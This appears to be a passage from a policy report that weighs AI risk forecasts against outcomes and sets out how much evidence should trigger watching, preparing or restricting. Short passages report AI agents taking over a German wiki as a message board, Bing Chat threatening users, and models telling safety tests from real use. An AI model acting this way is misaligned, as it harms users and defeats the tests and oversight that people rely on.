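Few studies have checked AI forecasts against what happened, and most of those cover AI's capabilities rather than the harm it causes. In these studies, forecasters usually underestimated how fast AI would progress.

| Forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of competition mathematics, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
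| Best score on a broad test of academic knowledge, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2030 (experts) or 2035 (superforecasters) | July 2025 |
| AI matches a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | After 2030 | By April 2025 |

The first two rows come from *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) by Jacob Steinhardt, who commissioned the forecasts from professional forecasters in August 2021. Both results were higher than the forecasters had thought likely.

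The third row comes from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, and the rest were mostly experts on particular risks. The institute scored the early results in 2025. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Across all the tournament's subjects, which included climate and energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found no clear link between accuracy on these questions and how dangerous people thought AI would be in the long run, so someone compiling a catalogue can't use the scores to decide whose long-run fears to trust.

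The last row relates most directly to a threat. For a 2025 study, the institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The typical expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. Most thought AI would gain this ability after 2030, but when the institute had a model tested, it could already match them.

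The experts clearly got the date wrong, but we can't yet tell whether they also misjudged the danger. If the yearly chance of such an epidemic really rose to 1.5% in April 2025, the chance of seeing none by December 2026 was still about 97.5%. At 0.3% a year, it was about 99.5%, so the absence of an epidemic is almost equally consistent with both figures.

Some forecasts have overestimated progress instead. The AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its "AI 2027" scenario and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. That scenario had described faster progress than most forecasters expected. Someone keeping a catalogue who relies on typical forecasts should probably expect new abilities to arrive earlier than predicted, but has no comparable record for correcting predictions of harm.

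### Gaps in the record

Nobody has a full list of predictions about AI. People remember Altman's remark about persuasion because he runs OpenAI and because persuasive AI arrived. Thousands of other predictions from 2023 are now hard to find, and many were too vague to score. Famous cases, including the ones above, are therefore weak evidence of what proportion of predicted threats come true.

Precautions also make the predictions harder to check. Since 2025 the leading companies have tried to stop their models from helping with biological weapons, and OpenAI has closed the accounts of influence operations it found. If these measures worked, they prevented events that would have confirmed the predictions. This is less of a problem for predictions about cyberattacks, because defenders can often see the attacks they stop.

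The record of agent incidents depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki and used it as a message board, and OpenAI commented publicly only after a report exposed it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the case similar to ones it had already shared, and that AI developers lack a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Fortune (2026) adds that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, and that the company had earlier refused to tell two members of Congress whether it knew of other cases. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to regulators within 15 days, or within two days for the worst, but regulators don't have to publish the reports.

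Differences in how much companies publish can greatly affect incident counts. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gathers 24 incidents, most of which probably happened in real use. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have described more cases in enough detail to include, so the counts don't show that its models misbehaved seven times as often. Ranking the two companies by these counts could penalise the one that published more.

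## How much evidence should be needed before acting on a threat?

Forecasters have been better at predicting what AI could do than what harm would follow, so people often have to respond to a threat before they know how serious it is. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks emerges, so governments can act too early or wait too long. Waiting may not bring clear data either, because more models can now tell a safety test from real use, which makes a good test result weaker evidence than it used to be.

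### Evidence first

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction from AI well enough to base policy on it. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, and scientists can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of smaller impacts and some physics. Forecasters of AI extinction have no similar past events or reliable theory to draw on, so they rely on their own judgment.

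Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less, and another quarter said 12% or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38%.

A good forecasting record doesn't show whether someone's estimates of rare events can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell them apart with fair confidence, because few of the imagined events are rare. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, something like a thousand would be enough,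 but no such test could include extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Anyone who wants to restrict AI because of a high estimated risk therefore has to justify the estimate.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that a measure is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, if it responds to harms nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. An emergency order against releasing a model would do all three.

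In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on controlling the models.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less cautious about their own forecasts. They wrote in 2024 that restricting AI development would probably make a catastrophe more likely. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also thought that policies should be helpful on balance whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible.

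### What speculative entries cost

A speculative threat's entry can do harm even if it leads to no bans, by taking staff time from better-evidenced threats. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe didn't make the public less worried about present harms, but an agency has a fixed number of staff. An analyst who spends a month on AI-made bank panics can't spend that month on AI-assisted intrusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers know strikingly little about how attackers use AI.

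Repeated false alarms can also cause warning fatigue, in which people respond less to later warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an AI tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on hospital records in 2021, it flagged 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Only about one in eight of the flagged patients had sepsis.

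Evidence from weather warnings is mixed on how much fatigue matters. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes and found that an earlier false alarm had little effect on their decisions to evacuate. A catalogue's readers may be more like the doctors, who get many alerts and seldom see a disaster, than like coastal residents, who can watch a hurricane approach on television.

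Rules based on a feared threat can also do harm. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, fearing that criminals would use it to hide their messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping, so tighter control would have made many people less safe.

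### The case against waiting

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that a high standard of proof makes governments systematically neglect some risks. One reason is that companies control much of the evidence. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other developers could not learn from the incident.

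Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Subtle prejudice in a model's statements is much harder to detect than open abuse of a group of people, which researchers can easily count. A record of success can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful flights had made engineers less attentive to warnings before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986.

Casper and colleagues also worry about who asks for more evidence. Tobacco companies spent decades paying for research and publicity that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. British and American studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950, but the United States didn't ban cigarette advertising on television and radio until 1971. S. J. Green, a former research head at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues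 see a similar danger in AI, where companies fund much of the research. They criticise a 2024 article calling for evidence-based policy because five of its 17 authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. Such ties are a reason to check an argument more carefully, but they don't refute it.

The tobacco comparison, like the inquiries into intelligence failures, relies on hindsight. The calls for more evidence look cynical because we now know that smoking kills. The encryption case also relies on hindsight, but it supports waiting for more evidence. Neither side has counted how often early action was right across all the industries where people disagreed about a danger.

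Casper and colleagues make a stronger argument by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. "Substantive" rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and "process" rules limit how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule produces the missing information.

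Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures for gathering evidence about AI risks, including registering the most advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Companies have an incentive not to keep these records voluntarily, because an opponent could use them in court. Lawyers advise engineers against writing about dangers in emails for this reason. Casper and colleagues expect the measures to cost developers fairly little, since several developers have already promised to do similar things. They concede that the information could lead to stricter rules later, but only if it persuaded lawmakers.

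### When worst cases should count

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strongest version of the precautionary principle is self-defeating. If governments must prevent every possible harm until someone proves an activity safe, they must also prevent the harms their own precautions might cause. After September 11, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result.

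Limiting advanced AI to a few companies could have a similar effect. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if many products rely on the same model, attackers can exploit the same flaw in all of them. Fewer outsiders could study the models, and the companies would gain a great deal of power.

In *Maximin* (2020), though, Sunstein says it can make sense to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome if nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much. AI may meet the first two conditions, but people disagree about the third. This rule also gives no clear answer if restricting AI has a catastrophic worst case of its own, such as a dictator with the only powerful systems. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, also wants policymakers to use tools other than probability when there is little evidence about a catastrophe.

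### A threshold for action

A simple calculation shows how the evidence needed depends on the measure. Let p be the chance that the harm happens if nobody acts, L the loss it would cause, e the share of that loss a measure would prevent, and C what the measure costs. Acting is worthwhile on average if

p × e × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (e × L).

The avoidable loss is e × L. Suppose a bank panic caused by AI would cost $50 billion, and officials are considering four measures for the next five years. All the numbers are invented.

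| Measure | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Avoidable loss | Worthwhile if the chance of a panic is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch for false stories about banks | $1 million | 1% | $0.5 billion | 0.2% |
| Prepare banks to answer rumours quickly | $50 million | 10% | $5 billion | 1% |
| Restrict some uses of AI in finance | $1.5 billion | 30% | $15 billion | 10% |
| Ban the most capable models | $30 billion | 80% | $40 billion | 75% |

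The ban requires a probability 375 times as high as watching does, so people can agree on a measure without agreeing on the probability. Suppose one group puts the chance of a panic at 3% and another at 0.38%, the same figures as the medians for extinction. Both groups should pay for watching, and neither should support restrictions. They only need to settle whether to prepare.

Cheap measures also increase the evidence needed to justify expensive ones. If preparation and restrictions are already in place, the expected damage from a panic falls from $50 billion to $31.5 billion. The ban could prevent $25.2 billion of that, which is less than it costs, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the panic were certain.

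The result is very different for extinction. If we value the deaths of eight billion people at $80 quadrillion, a ban that costs $10 trillion and prevents 80% of the risk is worthwhile if the probability of extinction is at least about one in 6,400. The superforecasters' median estimate is more than 20 times as high. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting such figures into the calculation at all.

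The calculation also assumes that the ban works, which may be less certain than the probability of the threat. If the ban had a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 80% and a 40% chance of raising it by 120%, it would not reduce the risk on average. Supporters of a ban therefore need evidence that it would reduce the risk, as well as evidence of the threat.

### Acting now or waiting a year

Reversible measures need less evidence because a mistake does less harm. Suppose there is an even chance that the bank panic is a real threat. If it is, the panic is certain to happen within five years unless someone prevents it. A study will settle the question in a year, and the ban costs $6 billion a year. The table shows the average gain over never acting.

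| Choice | If the danger is spread evenly over five years | If two-fifths of the danger falls in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ban for all five years | −$10 billion | −$10 billion |
| Ban for one year, then decide | +$2 billion | +$2 billion |
| Wait one year, then decide | +$4 billion | $0 |

A ban that officials will review after a year does better than one they can't lift. Whether to impose it at once or wait for the study depends on how soon the harm might come. These figures assume that the study succeeds and that officials lift the ban if the threat isn't real. Temporary rules often become permanent, and someone who expects that should judge the one-year ban as if it were the five-year one.

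### What the two sides disagree about

Some of the dispute is about facts. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions would delay a threat only briefly, because models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. If so, a restriction prevents less of the loss, and justifying it requires a higher probability of that loss. Someone who thinks governments could extend the delay to several years will accept much weaker evidence of the threat.

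Other differences are about values, such as how bad it is to restrict research or how much the lives of future generations should count. People also disagree about which error is worse. *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward* (Linford, 2026) relays an interview in which Sam Altman said the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI. Altman heads a company that sells this access, so he gains from it, while other people would suffer many of the bad things.

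More evidence may not end the dispute. Participants in the 2022 tournament had months to persuade each other and were paid for doing so, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers can't expect experts to reach a consensus.

People who disagree about the facts can still want the same policies. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI "deeply wrong" but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency, all of which are on Casper and colleagues' list. The two camps disagree most about restrictions on building and releasing models. It is more reasonable to demand strong evidence before imposing those restrictions than before adopting measures that would supply the evidence.

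### Agreeing on a trigger in advance

If-then commitments are meant to let people agree on precautions before they agree on whether a threat will arise. In Holden Karnofsky's example from *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a developer whose model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction would have to make sure that users couldn't easily get the model to do so. A sceptic who thinks no model will reach that point can agree without giving up much, and someone who fears it will happen soon gets a promise of protection.

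The wording of the trigger for action determines who has to prove what. Requiring action if tests show that the model is dangerous puts the burden on those who are worried, while requiring it if tests can't rule out danger puts the burden on the developer. Several companies used the second standard for biological weapons in 2025. It is safer, but a vague threat could keep it triggered indefinitely, because no test can rule out everything.

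A trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. If an ability doubles every six months and the safeguards take a year to build, the developer must start building them when the ability reaches a quarter of the dangerous level. Developers should choose the trigger before they see any results, since a company with a finished model has a strong reason to move the trigger.

If-then commitments triggered by test scores work badly for the bank panic, because no score would show that such a panic had become possible. The trigger could instead be an outside event. For example, if a false story written by AI causes unusual withdrawals at even one small bank, regulators could require large banks to rehearse their response within three months.

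### Measures that help against many threats

Some measures are worth their cost even if a particular threat is imaginary. Suppose the chance of an AI-made bank panic is only 0.2%, and preparing banks to answer rumours would therefore save an average of $10 million but cost $50 million. The same preparation would also help in an ordinary bank run. If such a run has a 5% chance and preparation would prevent $2 billion of the damage, that saves another $100 million on average, which covers the cost even if the AI threat isn't real.

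Narayanan and Kapoor call such measures "no regret" policies. Their examples include early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders better, which would make a biological attack harder with or without AI. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists protective equipment, indoor air cleaning, medical countermeasures, and help with computer security for organisations that can't afford much of it. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) propose a resilience agenda for American critical infrastructure, where they think companies are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

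We could come to regret some measures that improve resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend open release of models, so that defenders everywhere can use them, but acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Resilience is also much harder to organise than an order to a few AI companies, because it needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. They admit that the US government isn't known for doing this well. Resilience also wouldn't help in some of the most extreme scenarios, in which AI systems defeat every human defence.

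### From watching to restricting

A catalogue could link each entry to one of four responses, with a different standard of evidence for each.

- **Watch** if someone has described a mechanism and named signs that would show the threat getting closer.
- **Study** if a result could change what people do.
- **Prepare** if each step is plausible and the preparation is cheap or helps against other threats.
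- **Restrict** if incidents, experiments or measured abilities support the threat, and there is also evidence that the restriction would work.

AI-assisted intrusion already justifies preparation, and it meets the first condition for restrictions. The bank panic belongs under "study", with some cheap preparation. Officials shouldn't always have to follow the responses in order. If a harm could arrive within months and nobody could undo it, a short restriction may be sensible while researchers study the threat, as in the last column of the table on timing.

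Linking each catalogue entry to a response makes it easier to list speculative threats, because listing a threat no longer implies that anyone must take expensive action against it. It should also reduce warning fatigue, as long as the catalogue's keeper sends urgent warnings only about threats that have moved to a stronger response.

### Taking a threat off the list

Someone also has to decide when to stop watching for a threat, and quiet years are weak evidence against a rare one. Suppose a threat has an even chance of being real and, if real, happens once every 50 years on average. After ten quiet years, the chance that it is real is still 45%. If a real threat would happen every two years on average, ten quiet years lower the chance to about 0.7%. On the figures for the bank panic, a 0.7% chance would be too low to justify preparing but high enough to justify watching.

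Each speculative threat could have an expiry date, so that it leaves the active list after two years unless someone gives a reason to renew it, such as a new experiment or a more capable model. The catalogue's keeper could remove an entry earlier if a necessary step in the threat proved impossible, if another entry already covered it, or if nobody could reasonably think the threat likely enough to justify even the least demanding useful response. A new defence might justify a weaker response but not removal, because the defence may depend on people remembering why they built it.

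Whoever removes an entry should record why they removed it and what would justify restoring it. OpenAI left no such note when it removed persuasion, so outsiders can't tell what new evidence would matter. The catalogue's keeper should also archive the old entry with its history. Some Israeli officers lacked such a history when they read Hamas's invasion plan.
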